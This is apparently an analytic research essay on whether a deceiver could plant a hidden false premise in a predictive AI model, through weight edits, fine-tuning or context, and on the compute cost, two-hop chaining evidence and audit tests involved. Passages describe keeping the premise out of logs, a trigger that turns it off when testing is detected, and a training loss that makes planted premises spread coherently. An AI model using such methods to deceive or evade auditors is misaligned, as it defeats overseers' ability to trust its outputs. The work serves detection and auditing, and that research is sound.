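Training the premise into the network can save computation only if the edit is merged into the weights. The adapter has about 20 million parameters, and running it separately would add about 8 billion operations to a 200-token query, four times what the stored sentence adds. But a merged edit affects everyone who uses those weights, so a deceiver who wanted the premise to apply only to certain customers would need a second copy of the network.

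The weakest assumption is that quality is equal. On Qwen2.5-7B, the edit that took 11 seconds left intact 66% of facts of the same kind as the edited one and 92% of unrelated facts. That is better than ordinary fine-tuning but still a noticeable loss. A premise in the input doesn't change the weights.

Synthetic documents need far more queries to break even. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one (somewhat less with an adapter), so training on T tokens is cheaper than rereading a premise of p tokens after roughly

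3T / p

queries, whatever the size of the model. If the 80,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used for each fact averaged 500 tokens, T would be 40 million. Compared with rereading a 20-token sentence, the training would pay for itself after about 6 million queries. Compared with rereading a 1,000-token story, which is closer to what the documents convey, it would take about 120,000. If the system stored the 20-token sentence instead of rereading it, the break-even point for their 70-billion-parameter model would be more than a billion queries.

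## Testing whether the network chains a hidden premise with other facts in one pass

Training can make a network repeat a false premise without making it combine the premise with anything else it has learned. Suppose someone fine-tunes a network on the false statement that an inspector called Moreno checked pump 7 yesterday and found it sound. The network had already learned that Moreno works for a firm called Halden and that pump 7 supplies the north hall. For the distortion to be coherent, the network must also answer that someone from Halden checked pump 7 and that Moreno checked the pump that supplies the north hall. Each answer requires combining the premise with one of the facts it had already learned. If the network outputs that Moreno checked pump 7 but that nobody from Halden did, anyone who knows where Moreno works can see the contradiction.

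### Two-hop questions and the bridge entity

"Which firm checked pump 7 yesterday?" is a two-hop question. The network has to get from pump 7 to Moreno and then from Moreno to Halden, and it can't look up Moreno's employer until it has Moreno's name. Moreno is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the question leaves out.

A network that writes out its reasoning has little trouble with this. It can write "Moreno checked pump 7", which becomes part of its input and leaves only a one-hop question about Moreno's employer. But the written step states the premise. To keep the premise unstated, the network has to combine the two facts inside a forward pass, which is called latent composition, and print only "Halden".

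Latent composition adds nothing to m, so the only uncertainty is whether the answer will be right.

### Right answers that need no chaining

*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press et al., 2023) measures how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong when it can answer both of the one-hop questions behind it. This share is called the compositionality gap. If a model knows both facts for 100 two-hop questions and answers 60 of those questions correctly, its gap is 40%. Press and colleagues found a substantial gap in several models.

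A small gap doesn't prove that a model is chaining facts, because it could be using shortcuts. The bridge entity in "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" is John Lennon, but plenty of web pages mention both the song and Yoko Ono, so a model could link the song to Ono without identifying Lennon. Similarly, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might say the United States just because she is American. That answer is correct, since Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games, but the model would have reached it without using her birth year.

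The designer of a shortcut-free test tries to remove any question whose starting point and answer appear together in the training text, and any that the model can guess from half of the wording. This is hard for real-world facts because the training text is so large. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cite evidence that memorized answers explain most, though not all, of models' success at answering real-world two-hop questions without written reasoning. They also note that success in earlier tests varied a lot between subject areas.

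Memorization can't help the network with an invented premise, since no web page describes an inspection that never happened. But if Halden's staff check every pump in the plant, the network may well guess "Halden" without using the premise, and that answer will still fit the distortion.

### Two facts added by fine-tuning

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem of shortcuts by inventing the facts. They made up 693 chains, each naming a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace. In one, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay's birthplace is a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these chains. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

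To teach the models to chain facts, the training for 450 of the chains included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. For the other 243 chains, the training included only the single facts, in separate documents, and the two-hop questions served as the test.

All four models learned the single facts. With written reasoning, they could also answer most of the test questions, such as where Russ's spouse comes from, but without it their accuracy stayed at chance.

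Accuracy doesn't show whether the right city became more probable without becoming the top answer, which would matter for a system that reports probabilities. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues therefore compared the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city picked at random from the other test answers. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training, so the models gave the right city about as much probability as a wrong one.

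They also tried to make the network chain the facts by controlling which layers learned each fact and by rewarding the network for representing the bridge entity internally, but neither helped.

### When the facts did combine

Three changes to the set-up gave better results. The table is for Llama 3 8B without written reasoning.

| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance |
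| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt, mixed with ten unrelated chains | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% |

The same-document result may not involve much chaining. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model that always sees Russ, Hay and Showing together can learn to go directly from Russ to Showing. If so, the document's writer has already combined the facts, as writers of synthetic documents do when they spell out a premise's consequences.

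The last row is closest to the Moreno example, where the inspection is new to the network but the employer is not. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small sets of facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They fine-tuned Llama on one set, then asked it about things it could have learned only in pretraining, such as the year her favourite language came out.

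Llama recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, so it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs for which it recalled both facts (0.20 / 0.65). Nobody had written about these people before, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

In all of these questions, the new fact came first in the chain. The question about Halden also starts with the new fact (pump 7 to Moreno) and then uses an old one (Moreno to Halden). The question about the north hall starts with an old fact (the north hall to pump 7) and then uses the new one (pump 7 to Moreno), an order that Balesni and colleagues didn't test.

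Experiments on small networks suggest that chaining is harder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on symbolic facts. It reliably chained two facts only if it had used the second as the final step of other two-hop questions in training. In a similar experiment, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no questions whose bridge entity was missing from the two-hop training examples. A network has had no such training with a newly added premise, so it would be more likely to get Halden right than the north hall.

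Gao and colleagues got a rate much higher than 20% for realistic new facts by training a larger model on questions that combined those facts with older ones.

Someone who can't rely on the network to infer a consequence can train it on that consequence directly. If each consequence took 30 rewordings of 20 tokens, a rough estimate from the experiment with Russ and Hay, 1,000 consequences would take 600,000 tokens. By the earlier formula, training on that text once would use as much compute as rereading a 20-token premise for about 90,000 queries. A busy service could justify that much compute, but someone has to think of the 1,000 consequences, and the network could still give the old answer to a question about any other consequence.

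### Facts from pretraining in newer models

The models that Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned are now old. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested models available at the end of 2025 on facts they had learned in pretraining. He linked well-known facts in ways that people are unlikely to have written down, for example "Which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death?" The models had to answer immediately. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

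| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance, and Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4. Opus 4.5 didn't fail for lack of knowledge, since it got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

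Gemini's result is less certain than the others. Users can't turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly and discard any answer that came with reasoning. He estimates a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the score.

Adding filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, also raised the scores of Gemini and Opus 4. Filler carries no information about the answer, but the network can use the extra tokens for more computation before it replies. With filler, Gemini's scores rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Opus 4's scores rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions and from 5% to 7% on three-hop questions.

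Filler would suit a deceiver because it doesn't mention the premise, although anyone who saw the full input would notice the filler. Adding 300 tokens to a 200-token query multiplies the computation by about 2.5. All of the extra computation would count towards m if a system added filler only to make an invented premise work, but none of it would if the system added filler to every query because it also improves honest two-hop answers.

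The latest results are much stronger. In September 2026, Subramani compared OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in an informal test of 24 prompts. OpenAI's system reported zero reasoning tokens for every answer. In one group of prompts, the simplest starts from Belgrade and requires three steps: finding the inventor the city's airport is named after, counting the letters in his surname, and naming the element with that atomic number. The other prompts in the group replace a place name with a description, and each replacement adds a step.

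| How the question identifies Belgrade | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| As the national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The percentages come from asking the same question 20 or 50 times, so they measure how reliably a model answers that one question. Another chain of the same length could give quite different results. Even so, Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts.

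Subramani suspects that Astra's design explains part of the jump. Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once before it produces each token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that this adds hidden computation, as extra layers would. The added computation applies to honest and distorted answers alike, so every query takes more compute but m does not rise.

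A premise from pretraining might spread through a model like Astra fairly well, then, but there are two obstacles. Pretraining ends months before anyone uses the model, so it can't include a premise about yesterday's inspection. It could include a standing claim, such as that clinicians read every conversation on a certain service. The other obstacle is that the facts in these tests are mostly well known, and obscure ones may be harder to chain. When Greenblatt restricted the two-hop questions to facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%. (Gemini slipped from 60% to 53%, so the pattern isn't consistent.)

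### A premise in the context

Chaining is easier when the facts are in the input, at least for capable models. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 lookup tables for each step, such as a list of years and Nobel laureates, and repeated the whole problem several times. Without written reasoning, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This task mostly requires matching strings, so it is simpler than recalling facts from the weights.

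Smaller models can fail even then. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes what may be the simplest possible two-hop question, which is seven short sentences long. Three sentences give people's birth years, three say that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last is a question about a birth year that the text doesn't state directly. Guessing scores 33.3%. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained from scratch on up to a trillion tokens, only the largest transformers did better, scoring about 50%. If they guessed whenever they failed to chain, they chained the facts on only about one question in four. They lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

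Size alone can't explain that failure. Qwen3-8B has about as many parameters, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiments it could usually combine a new fact in the text with one it already knew. But it was trained differently and given a different task, in which only one of the two facts was in the text.

The same model almost never managed this when the new fact came from an adapter. This comparison is the most relevant to a hidden premise because only the premise's location changed. A deceiver can put the premise in the input, where the network infers more of its consequences but the words appear in the full log. Putting it in the weights leaves no words in the log, but the premise may then affect only the answers used in training. Computation hardly affects the choice, since m is tiny in both cases.

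An auditor can also look for a premise that does not spread to related answers. In the edited network that Hase and colleagues studied, related answers usually stayed as they were before the edit. A network with the invented inspection in its weights might likewise answer, truthfully, that no firm checked pump 7. To allow for the network's ordinary failures, the auditor would also have to ask two-hop questions about true facts. Suppose the network answered 18 of 30 such questions correctly, but only 6 of its answers to 30 two-hop questions about the inspection fitted the premise. That difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

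### Premises that only shift the odds

Two-hop tests may overstate how hard it is for a network to update on a premise like "the pump passed its inspection". Finding Moreno's employer takes two lookups, and the network has to finish the first before it can start the second. But it can revise the chance of a fault just by adding a number to the log-odds for each piece of evidence, such as −2.77 for the clean inspection, and it can find those numbers at the same time.

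Greenblatt's results suggest that current models are much better at adding recalled numbers than at chaining recalled facts. In one test, models had to add two numbers from memory, such as an element's atomic number and someone's age at death. A harder version also required them to name the element whose atomic number equaled the sum. The prompts repeated each problem five times for Opus 4.5 and included filler text for Gemini.

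| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two recalled numbers, then name the element | 7.3% | 36.0% |

(The harder version used a slightly different mix of facts, so the extra step may not explain the whole drop.)

A sum can also be useful when it is slightly wrong. When Gemini added six recalled numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total about 75% of the time, and a typical total was 288. An error of that size would usually give the wrong element, but a similar relative error in the pump's log-odds would change the probability of a fault by a few percentage points at most.

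These tests scored sums of whole numbers, so they don't show that a hidden premise would move a probability by the right amount. It didn't in the small network that Hase and colleagues edited. A larger network might do better, particularly if it computes its answers about the alarm, the leak and the inspection from one shared estimate of the pump's condition.

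## Why the chaining fails and what repairs it

A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so an early layer can't use anything a later layer computes. To answer "Which firm checked pump 7 yesterday?", the network has to identify Moreno early enough for the remaining layers to look up Moreno's employer. It also has to represent Moreno in a form those layers can use. Researchers have found evidence that networks fail in both ways, and one recent preprint has largely repaired the second failure.

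### Finding the bridge entity in time

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the activations of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters as they answered questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They copied the activations at one token and layer into a separate prompt that makes the model describe what those activations represent. If the model then describes John Lennon, the copied activations represented him.

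Lennon usually appeared in the early layers, at the end of the phrase that describes him, and Yoko Ono appeared later, at the last token of the question. In the 32-layer Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it knew both facts but still got the question wrong. Biran and colleagues suggest that a late first step leaves the second lookup to layers that don't store the required fact. In two of the six models, though, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

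Researchers tested this explanation by copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the network continue from there, so that it could use the layers it had already passed again. This fixed between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. Those figures are upper limits, because an answer counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to try.

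In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that bridge entities became detectable before the final answer on two-hop questions, as expected, but not on four-hop ones. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to a four-hop question was detectable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts and later layers select among them. An invented premise has fewer such associations, so it may depend more on step-by-step lookup, but these experiments covered only facts from pretraining.

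### Finding it in a usable form

Chaining depends on more than timing. The eight-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch had usually found the bridge entity by layer 5. To test whether the network represented an entity the same way everywhere, they replaced its activations for the bridge entity with activations for the same entity from a different fact. For example, activations for Moreno from a fact about who checked pump 7 might replace those from a fact about who trained a colleague. Early in training, the swap made the network answer incorrectly. Later, the network answered correctly after the swap more often, and its accuracy on new two-hop questions rose as well.

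The network still failed on questions whose second fact it had never used as a final step. Zhang and colleagues trace this failure to the upper layers. When a network learns "Moreno works for Halden" as a single fact, its lower layers can retrieve Halden and the upper layers only have to turn the result into an output, so the upper layers are not trained to look up Moreno's employer. In support of this, a linear formula predicted the final activations from those at layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

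They repaired this by giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the upper layers could look up whatever the lower ones could. Accuracy on the failing questions rose from near chance to 97% when the network had been trained to chain with the first fact, and to 84% when it hadn't. In versions trained on real facts in ordinary language, the repaired network reached 74% to 79% with that training and 62% to 66% without it. The network still runs eight layers, so the repair adds no computation per query. The result suggests that a looped model, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, could benefit from reusing its weights as well as from the extra computation.

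Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a similar mismatch between how a small network represents an entity as an output and as an input. When they took the network's activations at the point where it was about to output the bridge entity and inserted them where the second fact expects that entity as input, the network couldn't continue to the answer.

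They fixed this by adding training examples in which the network just repeats the bridge entity, such as "Moreno" followed by "Moreno". Small networks trained on these examples and the single facts, but on no two-hop questions, answered nearly every two-hop question in the simplest dataset. Accuracy fell as the number of relations per starting entity rose from one to nine. They also proved that a simplified one-layer model answers two-hop questions correctly when trained with the repetition examples and incorrectly without them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a similar result in another simplified setting.

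Training gives the one-layer model a direct link from the starting point to the answer, so it doesn't reason in two steps. Lin and colleagues found signs of such links in fine-tuned language models too. The route doesn't matter to a deceiver, since only the answers have to agree with one another. Pretrained language models can already repeat a name, so a lack of repetition examples can't fully explain why fine-tuned facts fail to combine.

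Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) studied that failure in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts the models didn't know. The models then recalled at least 97% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the questions that chained two of them.

Moving a model's own activations for the starting entity to a different layer raised that accuracy by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. For Qwen 2.5 7B on the biomedical facts, it rose from 12% to 50%. These figures are again upper limits, since they come from the most effective layers, but moving activations adds no new facts, so the model must already have stored the necessary ones.

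Dai and colleagues also explain why further training often doesn't help. Once a model can state the new fact, the training loss is close to zero, so more training hardly changes the weights, even if the fact hasn't reached the layers that would combine it with others.

### Writing a new fact as an entity

Shi combines these ideas to explain why fine-tuned facts don't chain, and bases a repair on that explanation. The main test has 213 questions in which the new fact comes first and the model could have learned the second fact in pretraining. In one, the model is fine-tuned on the claim that gelato comes from Portugal, and is then asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated. The right answer is now Lisbon, but the fine-tuned model still outputs Rome.

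Fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave the new facts correctly at least 97% of the time, and the original models gave 86% to 91% of the second facts correctly. But the fine-tuned models answered only 30% of the 213 questions.

Shi looked at the activations at the end of the bridge phrase, "the country where gelato originated". If the model had absorbed the new fact, they should resemble the original model's activations after "This is about Portugal". Shi measured the squared distance between the two, relative to the size of the original model's activations. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the typical distance rose from 0.70 before fine-tuning to 0.79 afterwards. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Portugal" without making the phrase represent Portugal.

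Replacing the activations confirmed that this mattered. When Shi inserted the original model's activations for the new entity at the bridge phrase in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions rose from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting activations for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. On a separate set of questions, inserting activations for the right entity helped most between layers 2 and 10 and stopped helping in late layers, as the timing explanation predicts.

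The repair adds two terms to the usual training loss:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss on the new fact and its paraphrases, and w is a weight, which Shi set to 3. The second term is

L_read = |h − e|² / |e|²

Here h is the network's activations at the end of the bridge phrase, and e is the original model's activations after a neutral sentence about the new entity. In the pump example, training would move h for "the inspector who checked pump 7" towards e for "This is about Moreno". L_keep penalizes changes to the activations for the same kind of phrase about three other subjects, such as the inspectors of three other pumps.

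This training reduced the distance at layer 24 from 0.79 to 0.16. The table gives the share of the 213 questions that each model answered correctly. In the last column, the original model answers the same questions with the original, true first facts.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with practice questions | AlphaEdit | Shi's loss | Model's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 27% | 53% | 71% | 54% |
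| Llama-3-8B | 30% | 34% | 46% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 31% | 48% | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 42% | Not tested | 78% | 61% |

With Shi's loss, the models combined a new fact with one they already knew more often than they combined two facts they already knew. The training included no two-hop questions. About three quarters of the test questions described the bridge entity in words that never appeared in training, and Qwen2.5-7B still answered 69% of those correctly.

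The choice of target was crucial. When Shi instead pulled the bridge phrase towards the vector that makes the model output the new entity's name, accuracy was only 22% or 23%. This supports the idea that outputting an entity's name and representing the entity are different inside the network.

The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted if the right name appeared anywhere in it and the model had two attempts with different wordings. Under a stricter score, which rejects answers that also name the bridge entity or the old answer, Qwen2.5-7B got 15% after fine-tuning, 50% with Shi's loss and 35% from its own knowledge. The absolute figures are therefore uncertain, but the ranking was the same under both scores.

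Shi then used a benchmark with 1,380 questions that combine a new fact with an old one. The model learns 20 facts at a time. Balesni and colleagues had found that Llama could answer about 20% of these questions.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | Shi's loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9% | 11% | 41% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8% | 17% | 49% | 67% |

The ceiling is the model's accuracy when the question names the bridge entity, so the model needs only the second fact. Measured against this ceiling, fine-tuning barely improved on the untrained Qwen model, while Shi's loss brought accuracy to 62% of it.

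Shi concludes that practice at reasoning doesn't repair chaining. The table supports this for the practice questions it covers, but Gao and colleagues had far more success with a larger model, background stories and multi-step questions. Shi's imitation of their method used smaller models and about five practice questions per fact, and reached only 34% to 38% on the 213 questions. More practice or a larger model might still repair chaining.

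### Edits that depend on a name

AlphaEdit ties each edit to the subject of the new fact. It does fairly well in the first of those two tables because each question names that subject. If a question doesn't name the subject, the edit may have no effect.

"Who checked the pump that supplies the north hall?" is a question of this kind. The new fact is about pump 7, and the network has to infer that pump 7 supplies the north hall. When the edited fact came second in the chain, or when both facts were edited, models edited with AlphaEdit answered only 2% to 12% of Shi's questions, while models trained with Shi's loss answered 73% to 94%. An auditor could therefore expose a distortion made with AlphaEdit by describing the pump instead of naming it.

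Plain fine-tuning also does well here, getting 81% to 89% correct when the answer is the newly learned word itself. So the question about the north hall may be easier for a fine-tuned language model than the one about Halden, the opposite of what results from the small networks suggested. Some of that success could be accidental, because fine-tuning on one fact damages a large share of similar facts. A model that had started to answer "Moreno" to any question about an inspector would get the north hall question right without identifying the pump.

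### The effect on neighbouring facts

Changing what a phrase represents can also change what similar phrases about other subjects represent. In an early version of the method, Qwen2.5-7B kept 32% of its correct answers about neighbouring facts without the L_keep term and 47% with it. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 8% and 30%.

The final version kept 66% for Qwen2.5-7B, 46% for Llama-3-8B and 62% for Qwen3-8B. All three figures fall between those for ordinary fine-tuning and AlphaEdit. On a smaller set of cases, using 30 other subjects in L_keep instead of three raised the figure for Qwen2.5-7B from 64% to 80% without reducing chaining.

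Dai and colleagues try a different repair, training a model's middle layers to resemble its later ones, and report that this nearly doubled chaining accuracy on Qwen2.5. In Shi's tests it did no better than fine-tuning on the 213 questions, and it left Llama-3-8B with only 3% of its neighbouring facts and 7% of unrelated ones. Side effects that large would make a distortion obvious almost at once.

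### How much of a barrier this leaves

The evidence suggests that chaining fails far more because of how fine-tuning stores a new fact than because the model can't combine facts. Someone who wanted the model to carry an invented premise into its other inferences could make the repair once, with a few seconds of training per fact, so poor chaining is a weak basis for a lasting safety argument.

The repair also bears on whether many false answers count as one error or many. After Shi trained a few phrases that refer to the new entity, consequences that nobody had written down followed. The bridge phrase therefore works much like the pump network's single estimate of a fault, and this similarity favours counting the false answers as one error.

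One preprint is limited support for these claims. Its largest model had 14 billion parameters, and its main tests stopped at two hops and scored names rather than probabilities. The method also needs a bridge phrase that represents an entity. A phrase such as "the result of yesterday's inspection" might work for a premise that changes the probabilities, but Shi didn't test any such premises.

How well a false premise spreads also depends on how it got into the network. Ordinary training doesn't include Shi's loss, so a developer would have to add it deliberately. A network that picked up a false premise by accident during fine-tuning would probably spread it poorly. Increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the fine-tuning score only from 30% to 38%. A premise absorbed in pretraining could spread better, since these models combined facts they had learned in pretraining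 a little over half the time without any special loss.

### What an auditor would see

If an auditor asked Qwen2.5-7B 100 questions about two-step consequences of an invented premise and 100 similar questions about true facts, the rates in Shi's main test would give the following results.

| Source of the first fact | Answers that follow from it | Answers that don't |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 54 | 46 |
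| Invented premise, fine-tuning | 30 | 70 |
| Invented premise, Shi's loss | 71 | 29 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, about 70 of the 100 consequences would fail to follow the premise. If the failures were independent, the chance that five answers would all follow it would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. So the distortion is far from coherent by the standard of exact conditioning.

The auditor still has to allow for the network's ordinary failures, here 46 in 100, and look for an additional 24 in 100. With about 65 questions of each kind, a standard test at the 5% significance level would detect a difference of that size about 80% of the time.

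A wrong answer can reveal the invented premise to the auditor. After fine-tuning, with or without the practice questions, between 25% and 56% of the errors named the bridge entity instead of the answer, which would be roughly 18 to 39 of the 70 failures. For example, the network would reply "Moreno" when asked which firm checked the pump.

If the deceiver had used Shi's loss, the comparison would show no shortfall, because the invented premise would combine with other facts more reliably than true facts do. Comparing the network's answers about neighbouring facts with those of an earlier copy would work better, since Qwen2.5-7B got about a third of these facts wrong after the edit.

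## Costs outside the forward pass: choosing the premise, switching it on and paying in training loss

Counting forward passes leaves out the work of finding a premise that changes the intended answers and applying it to the right questions. If the network already uses the premise during training, its training loss also rises. These burdens can easily outweigh the extra computation per query.

### Choosing a premise

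A deceiver has to find a premise that produces the answers it wants, but the network's forward pass only computes answers from a premise. The deceiver therefore has to search by trying candidate premises, even if each trial takes one pass.

Testing 10,000 candidate premises on 200 questions each, including some whose answers should change and some whose answers shouldn't, takes two million forward passes. For the 6.4-billion-parameter model with 200-token queries and 20-token premises, that is about four hours on a GPU that does 400 trillion operations per second. If one premise serves a million queries, the search adds 14 milliseconds to each. But if every query needs its own premise, the search becomes part of m, and deception is computationally burdensome because trying 100 candidates per query multiplies the computation by about 100.

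The search might also fail. Bengio and colleagues (2025) compare the search for good scientific theories to finding mountains with only an altimeter. You can measure the height of any spot, but you can't be sure you've found every mountain until you've visited every spot. A deceiver's search is easier because it needs only one adequate premise. It could also amortize the search by training a model to propose sentences that lower a given risk estimate, much as the Explainer learns to propose relevant statements.

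Finding a premise that changes little else is harder. The table compares the clean inspection with unspecified evidence that is 4.66 times as likely to turn up if there will be no leak as if there will be one. Both lower the leak risk to 2.7%.

| Question | Honest answer | Clean inspection | Evidence against a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a leak? | 11.6% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Is the pump faulty? | 20.0% | 1.5% | 13.4% |
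| Will the alarm sound? | 26.0% | 11.2% | 20.7% |
| The alarm sounded: will there be a leak? | 35.2% | 7.9% | 10.5% |

The distribution in the last column changes the other answers much less. Of all coherent distributions that put the leak risk at 2.7%, it has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the honest one.

However, a premise this narrow is useful only for lowering the risk of a leak. The premise of an attentive clinician in the chatbot example could make thousands of different replies look safe, but it would also distort answers about staffing and response times. A deceiver could avoid those side effects by using a separate narrow premise for each of the 10,000 judgements, but would then have to find 10,000 of them.

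### Applying the premise to some questions only

A deceiver might want to use the premise for the leak question and answer everything else honestly. The honest answers rule this out. A leak from a faulty pump is one way to have a leak, so

P(L) ≥ P(F) × P(L | F) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10

and the distorted 0.027 is well below that. To keep the 2.7% and the honest 50% leak risk for a faulty pump, the system must put the chance of a fault at 5.5% or less. If it keeps the honest 20% chance of a fault, it must put the leak risk for a faulty pump at 13.7% or less. Either way, at least one more answer has to be false.

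Exempting questions from the premise causes no such trouble when the premise is irrelevant to them, because their answers are the same either way. The simplest coherent policy is therefore to apply the premise to every question, which requires no switch. But then the premise also affects the system's answers to anyone testing it.

A switch that turned the premise off during tests would have to detect them. The Scientist AI's Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so any switch inside it must respond to something in the current query, including any history the surrounding software adds. An auditor can therefore replay a logged query word for word, get the same answer the operator got, and then change one detail at a time to see which changes alter the answer abruptly.

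The network can recognize a trigger within its usual forward pass, so m may still be zero. But its weights have to encode the trigger as well as the premise, and it will sometimes turn the premise on or off wrongly. If it turns the premise on for the leak question and off for the fault question, the direct answer and the answer averaged over a possible fault differ by 1.54 in log-odds.

A single bad switch would be conspicuous in GPT-6.1 Sol but easy to miss in Claude Haiku 5.5, where large gaps between direct and averaged answers are more common. Potash compared the two kinds of answer on 130 such questions per model, and the gap exceeded 0.5 on only 2 questions for GPT-6.1 Sol but on 32 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

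An auditor can do better by rewording the questions. Potash asked some of them in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent inconsistency. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, but after correcting for variation between wordings, the persistent part was about 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. A switch that responded to the topic would produce persistent inconsistency.

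The average signed gap in Potash's test was between −0.11 and +0.14 for every model, so direct answers weren't consistently far above or below the averaged ones. A premise that lowered only the final risk estimates would push the affected gaps in the same direction.

This check can catch an error even when the model gets every component right. In one question about batteries, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave a 67.35% chance that a slowly charged battery would keep its capacity. Its answers about the two production lines implied 60.5%, which was correct. The direct answer did not account for technicians using slow charging more on one line than on the other.

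### When the query contradicts the premise

Suppose the operator's query includes a message that the pump did not pass yesterday's inspection. The more reliable the message, the less likely a clean inspection becomes. On the assumption that the message gives information only about the inspection result, the table compares a system that treats the clean inspection as certain with one that treats it as strong evidence of fixed weight, 538 to 1, enough to raise the original 65% to 99.9%.

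| Honest chance of a clean inspection | Honest leak risk | Premise certain | Premise as 538-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (no message) | 11.6% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 25.5% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 27.8% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 28.0% | 2.7% | 19.2% |
| 0.01% | 28.1% | 2.7% | 26.8% |

With the certain premise, the answer is most wrong when the operator has the best reason to doubt it. An operator who had just entered the pump's failed inspection would notice that the forecast hadn't changed.

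The fixed-weight premise avoids this because strong enough contrary evidence outweighs it, and its answers remain coherent throughout. But anyone who can supply that evidence can cancel the distortion. A real network might match neither column, because training contains few examples of such contradictory evidence.

Evidence about the pump itself can outweigh the premise without contradicting it, so a premise of this strength hides a danger well only while there is little other evidence of the danger. The clean inspection divides the odds of a fault by 16 only once, while each independent alarm multiplies them by 9. The distorted leak risk is 7.9% instead of 35.2% after one alarm, 28.8% instead of 47.7% after two, and 46.1% instead of 49.7% after three.

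### The price in training loss

Suppose the honest probability of a leak is p, the network answers q, and training scores it by log loss. Its average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q equals p. The penalty for any other answer is the difference between the two losses:

D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

For the leak question, p is 0.116 and q is 0.027. The honest answer has an average loss of 0.359 nats and the distorted one 0.442, so the penalty is 0.083 nats, or the 0.12 bits given earlier. (A nat is the unit based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.) The penalty varies a lot between questions.

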